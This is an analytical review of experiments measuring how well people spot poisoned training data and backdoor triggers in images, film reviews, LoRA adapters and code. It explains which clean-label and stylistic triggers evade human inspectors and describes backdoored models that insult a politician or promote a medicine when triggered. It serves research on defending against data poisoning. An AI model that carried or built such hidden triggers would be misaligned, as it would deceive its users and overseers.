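# How well human inspection detects adversarial inputs and poisoned AI training data

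## What inspectors look for and how their success is measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training samples to change what a machine-learning model learns. A sample is one unit of training data, such as a labelled photograph, a web page, or a question with a model answer. An obvious defence is to have people inspect the dataset and remove whatever seems wrong. How well that works depends heavily on what the attacker changed and what the inspector is supposed to do after finding something.

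### Where people see training data

An image classifier is the simplest case. Developers collect pictures, people label each one ("cat", "stop sign"), and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. The developers then test the model on new pictures and deploy it. Large language models take more steps to train, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a typical process in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of raw internet text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of ideal answers. Finally, they train a second model on people's comparisons between answers and use its scores to train the first model further.

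A human reader is much more likely to find an attack at some of these stages than at others. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 300,000 years to read that much text once, so nobody reads it all. A person could, however, read a whole fine-tuning set of a few thousand answers.

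Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, collected the checks that makers of text datasets use. The first person to see a sample is often an annotator, whose job is to label it. An annotator can label a picture with an odd patch in the corner as easily as one without. Plenty of data never reaches an annotator because it comes from the web with a caption already attached. After labelling, project managers or other annotators may validate the data by marking items as correct or incorrect, either for a subset (a spot check) or for everything (a full review). Dividing the errors they find by the items they inspect gives an estimated error rate for the dataset. Once a project is running steadily, its managers can inspect a smaller share of each batch.

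Two other common checks assess the annotators more than the data. Managers can insert control items with known answers, and they can measure how often annotators agree with one another. Agreement is a weak guard against tampering, because if a poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog, every annotator will label it "dog".

Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduce text datasets, 314 of which report human annotation or validation. They found good or excellent quality management in most of those they assessed, but judged the effort subpar in 30% of the works. The samples people inspected to estimate error rates also tended to be too small. They want datasets to be stable, reproducible, accurate and unbiased, but don't mention sabotage among these criteria. They also cite estimates that honest errors affect 5.8% of labels in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and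 23.9% in TACRED, a collection for extracting relations from text. These estimates date from 2023 or earlier, and no newer count of the same kind turned up. Honest errors complicate the search for poison because a reviewer who flags an innocently mislabelled photograph has found a real fault, yet that flag counts as a mistake in a study of poisoning.

Finally, people inspect data when they already suspect a problem. Unlike routine reviewers, they have some idea of what to look for. NIST notes that attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in its standard performance figures. A sudden drop gives someone a reason to recheck the data, but many attacks don't affect the overall figures.

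### Poisoned samples and adversarial inputs

The main example is the backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, phrase or style, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can do well on every ordinary test because those tests do not contain the trigger.

An adversarial input is one altered to make a trained model produce a wrong output. NIST adds that it should resemble the original. People often cannot see the difference, but an input can be adversarial even if they do.

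Poisoned data has to be in place before or during training, because it works by changing what the model learns. An adversarial input usually arrives after training, when the model is in use, and works without changing the model. A reviewer of training data would therefore never see it, but someone monitoring the running system might. In one case that NIST recounts, a commercial phishing detector passed the web pages it was unsure about to security analysts. A backdoor attack requires both poisoned samples during training and, later, an input containing the trigger.

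An adversarial input can also be training data. In adversarial training, developers generate such inputs and add them to the training set with their correct labels so that the model learns to resist them. A reviewer who found one would be looking at an altered picture that isn't part of an attack. Retraining on data from live operation is riskier. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on signals collected while the plant runs, because normal readings drift over time. If an attacker has manipulated those signals, they become poisoned training data.

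### What the attacker changes

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning by the part of the sample that the attacker alters. This is the most useful division for a human reviewer because it determines what there is to see.

A label-only attack changes an example's label but not its content. For instance, an unaltered photograph of a cat is labeled "dog". A reviewer can easily see the mismatch, at least when the categories are as distinct as cats and dogs, but can't tell whether someone mislabeled the photograph maliciously or carelessly.

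A feature-only attack changes an example's content but keeps its label. For instance, an attacker might slightly alter the pixels in a photograph of a dog labelled "dog". The reviewer sees a correctly labelled dog, perhaps with a faint grain over the fur or no visible change.

A label-feature attack changes both a sample's label and its features. For example, a photograph of a stop sign might have a small yellow square near the edge of the sign and the label "speed limit". A reviewer who mistakes the square for a sticker can still detect the sample by its wrong label.

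The division does not separate attacks by the attacker's purpose. Backdoors, for instance, can be feature-only or label-feature attacks. The division also fits labelled images better than text. A raw web page has no label, so any poison must be in its content. In a fine-tuning set, the ideal answer serves as the label, and in a set of comparisons, the label is the judgment of which answer is better.

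A clean-label attack is poisoning in which every sample still carries a label that a person would call correct. Feature-only attacks are normally clean-label, as long as the content stays recognisable. Definitions vary slightly, in ways that matter for inspection. NIST uses the term for attacks in which the attacker controls the samples but not their labels. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, use it for poisoned images that look like the originals and therefore seem correctly labelled. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) defines it by human inspection, so the data should look natural and properly labelled to a person. Some attacks called clean-label at the time did not meet that standard.

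A sample may be clean-label in NIST's sense and still look tampered with. Whether a reviewer flags it depends on the instructions. A reviewer asked only whether the label is right will let it through. Zeng and colleagues asked their inspectors whether each image was clean and consistent with its label, which at least prompts them to examine the image itself.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 of the 1,000 photographs in a dataset. An inspector looks at all 1,000 and flags 105.

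| | Flagged | Kept as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

"Clean" here means only that the attacker left the sample alone. The usual measures all come from this table.

| Measure | How to compute it | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | poisoned samples ÷ all samples | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| Detection rate | poisoned samples flagged ÷ all poisoned samples | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
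| Miss rate | 1 − detection rate | 40% |
| False positive rate | clean samples flagged ÷ all clean samples | 45 ÷ 900 = 5% |
| Precision | poisoned samples flagged ÷ all flagged samples | 60 ÷ 105 = 57% |
| Sensitivity index (d′) | z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate) | 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.90 |

The last of these needs some explanation. It comes from signal detection theory, which engineers first worked out for radar and psychologists then took over. Imagine that each photograph gives the inspector some impression of suspiciousness. Poisoned photographs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The inspector sets a threshold and flags everything above it. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, then d′ is the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations. The function z turns a proportion into a position on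 the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.253 and 5% becomes −1.645. Subtracting one z-score from the other cancels the threshold and leaves the distance. A d′ of zero means that the inspector cannot tell poisoned from clean at all. (When an inspector catches every poisoned sample, or never flags a clean one, the formula gives infinity, and analysts nudge the rate slightly inward before computing it.)

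A detection rate is meaningless without the false positive rate, because an inspector can detect 100% of poisoned samples by flagging the whole dataset. Suppose a second inspector flags 60% of the photographs at random, without looking at them. On average, this inspector flags 60 of the 100 poisoned samples, matching the careful inspector's 60% detection rate, but also flags 540 of the 900 clean ones. The false positive rate is therefore also 60%, precision is 10%, the same as the poison rate, and d′ is zero.

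Comparisons with random guessing also depend on how many samples the guesser flags. Zeng and colleagues put the miss rate of random guessing at around 90% for a dataset with a 10% poison rate. That is correct if the guesser flags 10% of the samples, but one who flags half of them would miss only half of the poisoned samples.

Suppose the careful inspector lowers the threshold for flagging a sample and now flags 80 poisoned and 131 clean samples. The detection rate rises from 60% to 80%, but d′ stays at 1.90 because the inspector is no better at telling poisoned samples from clean ones. Precision drops to 38%, so most of the flagged samples are clean. Someone who looked only at the detection rate would wrongly conclude that the inspector had improved.

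Precision falls as poison becomes rarer, even when the inspector is just as skilled. Researchers also compute it on different sets of samples. Zeng and colleagues want a set of trustworthy samples, so when they compare automated methods, they report the share of samples selected as clean that really are clean. For the original inspector, that figure is 855 out of 895, or 95.5%, but keeping samples at random would already give 90%.

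### Filtering, alarm and the final safeguard

People inspect data either to filter it or to raise an alarm. When filtering, they try to remove every bad sample so that developers can train on the rest. To raise an alarm, they need to find only one, which shows that an attack took place. Goldblum and colleagues similarly distinguish technical defences that detect poisoning from those that produce an unaffected model despite it.

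The inspector in the table is a poor filter, lowering the poison rate only from 10% to about 4.5% and leaving 40 poisoned samples among the 895 that go on to training. The measure that matters then is residual risk, the chance that enough poison survives inspection to change the model, which depends on how little poison the attack needs. Some uses of inspection leave almost no room for error. For example, many automated defences start from a small set of samples that the defender believes to be clean. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested one such detector with a reference set of 100 images. It caught 99.95% of the poisoned samples in the data when all 100 images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. No later repeat of the test was found.

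The same inspector does far better as an alarm, because failing would mean missing all 100 poisoned samples. That would almost never happen if each miss were independent of the others, but this is a large assumption. An inspector who can't see a faint change in one photograph will probably not see the same change in a hundred. The inspector would also flag about 50 of 1,000 clean photographs, so a flag alone doesn't prove tampering. Somebody has to look at the flagged photographs again and conclude that a person tampered with them. Label-only attacks make this harder, because a reviewer can easily spot a cat labelled "dog" but correct it as an annotator's mistake, which removes the sample without revealing the attack.

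Much of the trust in inspection rests on what Zeng and colleagues describe as the traditional view, that human supervision is the "final backstop" against data poisoning. They trace this view to a widely cited survey by Goldblum and colleagues, who wrote that developers automate and outsource data curation and that the absence of trustworthy human supervision leaves them open to manipulation. Zeng and colleagues take this to imply that people could prevent poisoning by inspecting the data.

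That reading goes further than the survey does. Goldblum and colleagues were writing about supervision of the whole data collection process, which would include knowing who supplied the data and how. Inspection in the narrower sense means judging samples one at a time by looking at them. Someone could think supervision is indispensable and still doubt the value of inspection. NIST warned in 2025 that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult, and its advice on attacks aimed at particular inputs includes access controls and records of where data came from. Zeng and colleagues tested the narrower claim with 48 inspectors from professional data-labelling companies.

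## Experiments with poisoned images

### Professional inspectors and 16 poisoned datasets

Zeng and colleagues ran their test in 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 photographs and poisoned 100 photographs in each, using a different attack for each dataset. The poisoned photographs sat at the same positions in all 16, which made the attacks easier to compare. Three people inspected each dataset, and nobody inspected more than one, because searching the first could have changed how they searched the second. Inspectors viewed each photograph with its label on a web page and decided whether the image was clean and consistent with that label.

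One dataset contained a label-only attack, which used random wrong labels. Ten contained label-feature attacks, with triggers such as a small patch, a watermark, a layer of noise, a reflection or a slight warp. The remaining five contained feature-only attacks, which left the labels correct.

| Attack type | Datasets | Inspectors | Detection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 1 | 3 | 91.67% | 2.7 |
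| Label-feature | 10 | 30 | 89.2% | 2.6 |
| Feature-only | 5 | 15 | under 14% | about 0.25 |

The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean photographs, and the last column uses that overall rate for all three types. For the label-only attack, z(0.9167) is 1.38 and z(0.0913) is −1.33, so d′ is 1.38 + 1.33, or about 2.7. For the feature-only attacks, z(0.14) is −1.08, so d′ is −1.08 + 1.33, or about 0.25. These figures are approximate because they come from averaged rates. The second is also sensitive to the false positive rate: if inspectors of the feature-only datasets flagged only 5% of clean photographs, their d′ would be about 0.56, and if they flagged 14%, it would be zero.

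In a dataset of 1,000 photographs, 10% of them poisoned, the label-only rates mean that inspectors would flag about 92 poisoned photographs and 82 clean ones. Removing everything flagged would cut the poison rate to about 1%. With a feature-only attack, the inspectors would flag about 14 poisoned photographs and the same 82 clean ones, and removing them would cut the poison rate only to about 9.5%.

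Zeng and colleagues describe the feature-only result as close to random guessing, which they say misses 90% of the poison when the guesser flags 10% of the photographs. That comparison is fair for this dataset because the inspectors flagged about 96 photographs in 1,000. Someone who flagged 96 at random would miss 90.4% of the poison, and the inspectors missed a little over 86%. For the label-only dataset, a fair comparison is a guesser who flags about 174 photographs, who would miss 83% of the poison, while the inspectors missed 8%.

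Adding a trigger to a mislabelled photograph didn't make the inspectors more likely to catch it. They caught 91.67% of the photographs with only a wrong label and 89.2% of those with a wrong label and a trigger. The most likely explanation is that they mostly checked labels, which is the usual work of data-labelling companies. The experiment can't confirm this, because the inspectors gave a single answer covering both labels and triggers. An inspector who flagged a mislabelled photograph with a patch in the corner might have noticed the label, the patch or both.

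The label-only figure also rests on three people, who together caught the equivalent of 275 out of 300 poisoned photographs. People may catch fewer if the attacker is more careful. Zeng and colleagues used random wrong labels and left out targeted ones, such as labelling cats as dogs, reasoning that the two are equally hard for a person who judges one sample at a time. That seems doubtful for pictures this small, because a blurred cat labelled "dog" could easily pass, while a cat labelled "airplane" is obviously wrong.

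CIFAR-10 photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Inspectors may miss slight damage in a picture that is already blurred, or mistake ordinary blur for tampering, which could explain some of the false positives. But even a tiny patch covers a visible part of a picture this small. Zeng and colleagues name image resolution and subject matter as questions for later work.

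### Telling altered pictures from genuine ones

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, tested how well people detect altered images without seeing their labels. They compared a trigger they had designed, which warps a picture slightly, with four older kinds. For each kind, they altered copies of the same 25 photographs of German traffic signs and mixed the copies with the originals. They taught forty people how the attack worked and what its traces looked like, then asked them to judge whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers per trigger.

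| What the inspector could see | Detection rate | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| A pattern blended into the picture | 98.6% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Wavy stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| A reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| A slight warp | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.2 |

Nguyen and Tran reported these results as error rates, from which the detection rates and d′ can be calculated. The warp was clearly the hardest to spot, but their conclusion that people cannot detect it goes too far. Their inspectors flagged about 39% of all the pictures, and someone who flagged that many at random would miss about 61% of the altered ones. The inspectors missed 38.6%, which Nguyen and Tran describe as not far from the 50% that random selection would give.

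People caught warped images most often when a round sign wasn't quite round or a sign's edge was slightly bent. Real signs can look like this too, though few in the dataset did. Inspectors can use such clues only if they know what is normal for the dataset as well as what a traffic sign looks like.

The task was easier than reviewing a real dataset in several ways. Half of the pictures were altered, the inspectors knew which kind of alteration to look for, and the set included the original of each altered picture. It was harder in one way, because the inspectors judged only the pictures and could not use the wrong labels that the attack also gives to poisoned training pictures. Zeng and colleagues included the same warp among their ten label-feature attacks, where a wrong label gave inspectors a second clue. Nguyen and Tran, however, assumed that the attacker trains the model and delivers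 it finished, so the victim never sees the training data. Their test is therefore more relevant to a person watching the inputs to a running model than to one reviewing training data.

A more recent test used larger pictures and found no sign that people could see the trigger. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an attack on developers who use an image generator to enlarge a small training set with variations of its pictures. The attack adds the trigger during generation and leaves the label correct. The researchers briefed 20 people on what triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five pictures, each with exactly one poisoned picture, and asked them to pick it out.

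They drew 200 groups from each of three collections. People picked the wrong picture 80.78% of the time for a subset of CIFAR-10, 80.43% for a subset of ImageNet and 79.45% for a collection of car photographs. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. If all 20 people judged all 200 groups, each collection produced 4,000 choices, and chance alone would typically move the result by about 0.6 percentage points. The results are therefore about what guessing would produce.

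The ImageNet and car images have a much higher resolution than CIFAR-10, so low resolution can't be the only reason people miss feature-only poison. However, the attack differed from those of 2022, and generated images may be a special case. Xiang and colleagues argue that generated images have unavoidable flaws, which make a trigger harder to identify. A reviewer who has learned to ignore these flaws might also ignore a trigger.

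### Deciding whether a picture is fit for training

In both of those tests, people only had to look for tampering. Someone preparing a dataset also has to check other things, such as picture quality and whether the caption fits. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) includes a test closer to that job. The attack targets text-to-image models. It places a company's logo inside training pictures, for example on a bag or a wall, and leaves the captions unchanged. The trained model then adds the logo to pictures when users haven't asked for it, and their requests don't need to contain a trigger.

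Evaluators saw 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, mixed with 25 originals. The pictures appeared one at a time with their captions. Jang and colleagues asked the evaluators to imagine they were preparing a dataset for a model, and warned them that someone might have manipulated some pictures for a malicious purpose. The evaluators either accepted each picture or gave a reason for rejecting it: it looked manipulated, was of poor quality, didn't match the caption, was offensive, or had some other problem.

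Jang and colleagues describe the resulting detection rates as low, and the model GPT-4o did little better. When they pasted logos of similar size at random positions for comparison, evaluators caught them easily, so the evaluators were paying enough attention to notice a logo that looked out of place. They had little reason to object to a logo that blended into the scene, because ordinary photographs are full of logos. The repetition of one unfamiliar logo across 25 pictures might have revealed the attack, but people who judge one picture at a time can easily miss it.

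People do much better when they know what to look for. In a separate task, Jang and colleagues showed evaluators the logo and asked whether it appeared in pictures that the poisoned model had produced. They found it in 85% of the pictures in which an automatic detector had found it. These weren't the training pictures, so the two tasks aren't directly comparable.

The scoring in the first task may understate how much poison the evaluators would have kept out. Jang and colleagues counted a detection only when an evaluator rejected a picture as manipulated. Someone who noticed a smudged logo and rejected the picture for poor quality would also have removed the poison, although such rejections wouldn't alert anyone to an attack.

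### Invisibility without an inspection test

Researchers sometimes call poison invisible without measuring whether people can see it. Nightshade, another attack on text-to-image models, is a well-known example. *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) introduced it with a poisoned picture of a castle, which still looks like a castle to a person but teaches the model to draw an old truck. The paper includes a study with crowdsourced participants, but it measured whether poisoning had succeeded against the image generator SDXL. It did not measure how often reviewers would spot the poisoned pictures in a training set, so the claim that people can't see the poison needs separate evidence.

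Such claims have been wrong before. In 2020, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* compared several attacks that their inventors had described as clean-label, and some left plainly visible damage. One attack, whose inventors had discouraged large changes without setting a firm limit, turned a photograph of a cat into something unrecognisable. Another covered a picture of an airplane in heavy noise. Its inventors had allowed each pixel value to change by up to 10% of its full range.

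The comparison then limited every attack to changing pixel values by about 3% of their range, and all of them became much less effective. At that time, an attacker had to choose between poison that worked well and poison that looked clean. Later attacks seem to have reduced this trade-off. Two years later, Zeng and colleagues included a feature-only attack that could change pixel values by about 6%, twice the comparison's limit, and their inspectors still missed most feature-only poison. In 2026, Xiang and colleagues reported that the trigger their participants couldn't find still worked on 98% of test pictures for the CIFAR-10 subset, 72% for the ImageNet subset and 40% for the cars.

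A pixel limit is a rough measure of what people notice. A slight warp can change many pixel values along the edges of a sign without attracting attention, while a small bright patch stands out even though it changes few pixels. Only a test with people can show whether they see the difference.

### Why the fooling rates cannot be ranked

Researchers who design attacks often report a "fooling rate", the share of judgments that people got wrong. The tests differ too much to rank the attacks by stealth using these rates.

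| Test | Task | Poison rate | What inspectors knew | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Decide whether the image is clean and matches its label | 10% | To check image and label | About 90% of poison missed by someone who flags 10% | 8% missed (label-only), 11% (label-feature), over 86% (feature-only) |
| Nguyen and Tran | Decide whether the picture is genuine | 50% | How the attack works and what it looks like | 50% wrong | 39% of warped pictures missed; 1% to 9% for older triggers |
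| Xiang and colleagues | Pick the poisoned picture out of five | 20% | What triggers typically look like | 80% wrong | 80% wrong |
| Jang and colleagues | Accept or reject the picture for training | 50% | That some pictures might be manipulated | No fixed level; compare with rejections of originals | Low detection rate |

If a trigger were completely invisible, people would be guessing, and their error rate would be about 90% in the first test, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. People missed 86% of the feature-only poison in 2022 and chose wrongly 80% of the time in 2026. The 2022 attacks were probably slightly easier to see despite the higher error rate, because that rate is a little below what guessing would produce in the same test, and the 2026 rate is not.

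Measuring sensitivity instead of errors removes part of the problem. The people who judged the warped traffic signs had a d′ of 1.2. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, they would pick the wrong picture a little over 40% of the time in a one-in-five test, where guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. On that scale, the warp is far easier to see than the trigger from 2026. Comparing 39% directly with 80% gives the same order, but it mixes the real difference in visibility with the difference in task.

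The term "fooling rate" can also cover different kinds of mistake. Nguyen and Tran counted errors on both clean and altered pictures, reasoning that a subtle trigger makes people doubt genuine pictures too. People caught 97.7% of the reflections and only 91.3% of the patches. The combined error rate was still slightly higher for reflections (7.7%) than for patches (7.4%), because people wrongly suspected 13.1% of the genuine pictures in the reflection test. An attacker who wants to get poison past a reviewer would care mainly about the altered pictures, although false alarms do take up the reviewer's time.

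A one-in-five test has no false positive rate in the ordinary sense, because a person must choose one picture from every group even if all five look clean. This makes the test a sensitive way to find out whether a trigger is visible at all, since the result doesn't depend on how suspicious the person is. But the result doesn't predict how many pictures the same person would flag in a dataset that might contain no poison.

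Even a perfect conversion to d′ would not remove the differences between studies in pictures, inspectors and instructions. An inspector who has just learned that an attack bends the edges of traffic signs may have a high d′ for bent edges and a low one for everything else. To rank attacks fairly, researchers would have to give comparable inspectors the same task, the same source pictures and equally good instructions. Nguyen and Tran came close to this for their five triggers, and Zeng and colleagues for their 16, so comparisons within either test are much more reliable than comparisons between them.

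### Researchers testing their own attacks

Nguyen and Tran, Xiang and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues all tested attacks that they had designed. Three of the five feature-only datasets that Zeng and colleagues tested used versions of Narcissus, an attack that four of them had helped to create. Zeng and colleagues were also introducing an automated method for finding clean data, and the case for it is stronger if people do badly at the same task.

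Researchers make many choices that affect how visible an attack looks, including which pictures to use. Jang and colleagues left out pictures in which the logo repeatedly failed to look realistic, such as smooth snowfields, and favoured busy pictures where it would stand out less. A competent attacker would do the same, so this is a reasonable test against a determined attacker, but the resulting detection rate applies only to pictures chosen to help hide the logo.

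Comparisons with older attacks may be biased in another way, because the visibility of a patch or a reflection depends on how large or strong the researcher makes it. Nguyen and Tran selected a warp that they judged almost invisible, but they may not have taken the same care with the four rival triggers. Their inspectors caught each of those triggers over 90% of the time, though its inventors might have chosen a fainter version for such a test.

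Selective publication probably matters as well. A team whose volunteers spot the trigger at once can weaken it and test again, or leave the human test out of the paper. Readers then see mostly the attacks that people missed. Xiang and colleagues let readers make a small check of their claim by printing five groups of pictures, each with one poisoned picture to find, and giving the answers in an appendix. Five groups are too few to test the claim reliably, since a guesser would get one right on average, but readers can at least see what the participants' task was like.

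Some design choices in these tests favoured the inspectors. Nguyen and Tran taught people what to look for, and Xiang and colleagues told participants that every group contained a poisoned picture. If people still fail under such conditions, reviewers with less information would probably do no better. The bias casts more doubt on the exact detection rates than on the broad finding that people often miss subtle changes when the label is correct.

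Zeng and colleagues reported that people caught about nine in ten mislabelled photographs and did far better on them than existing automated methods. This result is the least open to suspicion, because the researchers were promoting an automated method of their own.

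## Experiments with poisoned text and code

A reviewer can take in a small photograph at a glance but has to read a text from beginning to end, so inspecting text is slower. Tampering also looks different in text, where a trigger may be a stray phrase, an odd sentence structure or just a writing style. In code, it may be just an unusual choice of names.

### Ten kinds of poisoned film review

You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, used a standard collection of short film reviews used to train models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They hired seven students, all native English speakers with no other part in the project. The students first labelled the sentiment of 220 reviews, some clean and some poisoned, and then rated how closely poisoned versions of 20 reviews matched the originals in meaning and style. By the time they began searching for poisoned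 reviews, they had seen many examples and had done a practice round with explanations.

The seven students looked through 200 poisoned and 200 clean reviews, 20 to a page, and picked out the ones that stood out. Each page had ten clean reviews and one poisoned review from each of ten attacks. With 20 reviews per attack, the students made 140 judgements on each attack.

Five of the attacks were existing ones. You and Lowd designed a subtler counterpart to each, built around a single trait of its style.

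| Existing attack, as a reader sees it | Missed | Subtler counterpart | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same stray phrase about a 3D film | 22.1% | Emphasis on how the film looks in 3D | 72.1% |
| The same sentence structure every time | 37.9% | Short, choppy sentences | 64.3% |
| Biblical English | 36.4% | Old-fashioned wording | 45.0% |
| The style of a tweet, with hashtags | 54.3% | Informal wording and internet slang | 64.3% |
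| A rewording in no particular style | 93.6% | A conversational tone | 76.4% |

The stray phrase appeared once on every page and was the easiest to catch, but the students still missed it in more than a fifth of their judgements. Some may have realised only partway through that the phrase was a sign of poison.

The subtler version was clearly harder to spot in the first two rows. The differences for Biblical English and tweets are only about nine and ten percentage points, which could be due to chance with 140 judgements of each version. In the last row the subtler version was easier to spot, because the attack it replaced had no distinctive style to notice. However, the poisoned model misclassified only 10.9% of the reviews meant to trigger that earlier attack. The conversational tone worked on 83.3%, and the students missed it about three times in four. The trade-off between effect and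 stealth that limited image attacks in 2020 had largely disappeared for film reviews by 2025.

The false positive rate is uncertain because You and Lowd plot the students' accuracy on clean reviews but don't print the number. A rough substitute is the rate at which the students flagged reviews reworded in no particular style, which was 6.4%. You and Lowd describe these reviews as nearly identical to the originals. If the students flagged clean reviews equally often, d′ would be about 2.3 for the stray phrase and 1.2 for the slang. But the originals are clipped fragments, which may look odder than smooth rewordings. If the students flagged 20% of the clean reviews, d′ for the slang would be only about 0.5.

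Checking labels would help against some of the existing attacks but not against their subtler counterparts. In the labelling job, most of the students agreed with the label for only 17.7% of the reviews with the fixed sentence structure, because the rewording had often destroyed the meaning, and for 69.2% of those with the stray phrase. Both attacks were supposed to be clean-label, and You and Lowd suspect that the wrong labels account for part of their effect on the model. For four of the five subtler attacks, the students agreed with every label, compared with 92.9% for clean reviews. Each of these figures is based on at most 20 reviews, so one or two reviews may account for the gap.

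### Why automated quality scores mislead

Researchers who design text attacks often measure stealth with automated scores instead of asking people. Some scores measure how similar a poisoned text is to its original. Another, perplexity, measures how unlikely the words are according to a language model, and researchers treat a low value as a sign of natural writing. You and Lowd computed six such scores on 2,000 pairs of clean and poisoned texts for each attack and compared them with the students' judgements.

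The stray phrase scored highest of the ten attacks on two similarity measures, ParaScore (0.939) and one based on a sentence encoder (0.818), but students also caught it most often. Its scores are high because it leaves almost all of the original words in place. A reviewer never sees the original, though, and notices only that a sentence breaks off to mention a 3D film. A complete rewording shares few words with the original and scores lower, but it can read well.

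Average perplexity fell under all ten attacks, including the stray phrase, so by this measure even an irrelevant insertion made the reviews more natural. This is probably because the original reviews are so clipped that any run of ordinary words makes them more predictable.

You and Lowd found no strong correlation between the automated scores and human judgement. In a rough check using their printed figures, the correlation across the ten attacks between ParaScore and the share of reviews missed is about −0.1, and for the sentence encoder it is about −0.3. With only ten attacks, neither differs clearly from zero. The students' ratings of how closely the style matched the original correlate much more strongly with the share missed, at about 0.8, partly because the same seven people gave the ratings and did the search. Still, this suggests that briefly having people rate samples would predict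 how often an attack goes unnoticed better than the automated scores do.

The disagreement weakens some older claims that poisoned texts are invisible to people. Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, reasoned that people can easily spot poisoned texts with wrong labels and that rare trigger words make sentences abnormal, so they proposed poisoned texts with neither. One of their examples is an ordinary sentence about the thrill of watching football, with the correct sentiment label. To keep such texts inconspicuous, they set limits on a similarity score and on perplexity, and argued that people would not notice texts within the perplexity limit. Given the results from the film reviews, that limit is a weak guarantee, although people would probably still not notice a sentence like the one about football.

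One 2021 test of whether people can detect poisoned text mixed 40 poisoned texts with 160 clean ones, a poison rate of 20%. You and Lowd note that earlier tests usually covered a single aspect, such as whether a machine had written the text or whether its label was right. A reader can do well at either task and still be poor at finding poisoned text, particularly now that machines also write much clean text.

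### Stray sentences and suspicious topics

In December 2025, Chen, Sun and colleagues tested several triggers on a larger group of readers for *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*. Their attack uses adapters, small add-on files that fit a language model to a particular task and are shared freely online. The attacker publishes a tampered adapter, so, as with the warped traffic signs, its users never see the poisoned training data.

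The readers were 34 students, 18 of them computer science graduates and 16 from other subjects. For each trigger, they saw five texts, one of which contained the trigger, and chose the one they thought was tampered with, judging only by how natural the text seemed. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

One trigger was a demand in capital letters to see private details, added to the end of a paragraph about a property dispute. Of the 34 students, 33 picked it out (97.1%). When Chen and colleagues replaced the demand with a bland suggestion to consult a website, only 15 students found it (44.1%). In a different task, they reworded a stiff sentence as a casual opening to an answer, which 8 students found (23.5%). Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these detection rates correspond to d′ values of about 3.4, 0.8 and less than 0.2. The website version still worked 79.7% of the time,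 down from 82.0% for the original demand, and the casual opening worked slightly more often than the sentence it replaced.

The other two triggers were topics: any question about Joe Biden, and any medical question involving a basketball player. The students found these less often than guessing would predict, which means that at most 6 of the 34 chose correctly. Guessing would give about 7 correct answers on average, and quite often 5 or fewer, so the result doesn't show that the students were worse than guessers. It also shows no sign that anyone noticed the trigger.

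That is unsurprising, because a patient might mention basketball and no word in such a question is out of place. The evidence of tampering is in the answers, where the model insults the politician or recommends one company's medicine, but Chen and colleagues showed the students only inputs. Someone reviewing a poisoned fine-tuning set would also see the answers, and might notice that every reply about one politician was hostile. That would require comparing replies, a skill the five-choice test did not measure.

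### Three engineers read 1,125 functions

A function, a short self-contained piece of a program, has to run, so an attacker who changes one and wants to avoid notice will usually leave its behaviour intact. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether software engineers could find such changes in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*. The attacks targeted models that read a function and produce a name or short description for it.

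Three engineers took part, each with a computer science degree and at least four years of Python programming experience. Yang and colleagues explained data poisoning and backdoors to them but did not describe the triggers. Each engineer then read three sets of 375 functions, and each set contained one kind of trigger. The functions came from collections with a poison rate of 5%. The reported detection rates are mostly multiples of one fifteenth, so each set probably contained 15 poisoned functions, or 4%.

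| What the engineer sees | Detection rate of each engineer | Average detection rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same lines that never run, in every poisoned function | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 44 minutes |
| Lines that never run, worded differently each time | 86.67%, 80%, 100% | 88.89% | 67 minutes |
| Changed variable names, different in each function | 0%, 6.67%, 6.67% | 4.45% | 126 minutes |

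Yang and colleagues also reported a "false positive rate", defined in the usual way, which averaged 96.99% for the changed names. Taken literally, this would mean that the engineers flagged about 349 of the 360 clean functions but at most one of the 15 poisoned ones, giving a d′ of about −3.6. They could not avoid flagging the poisoned functions so consistently without being able to recognise them.

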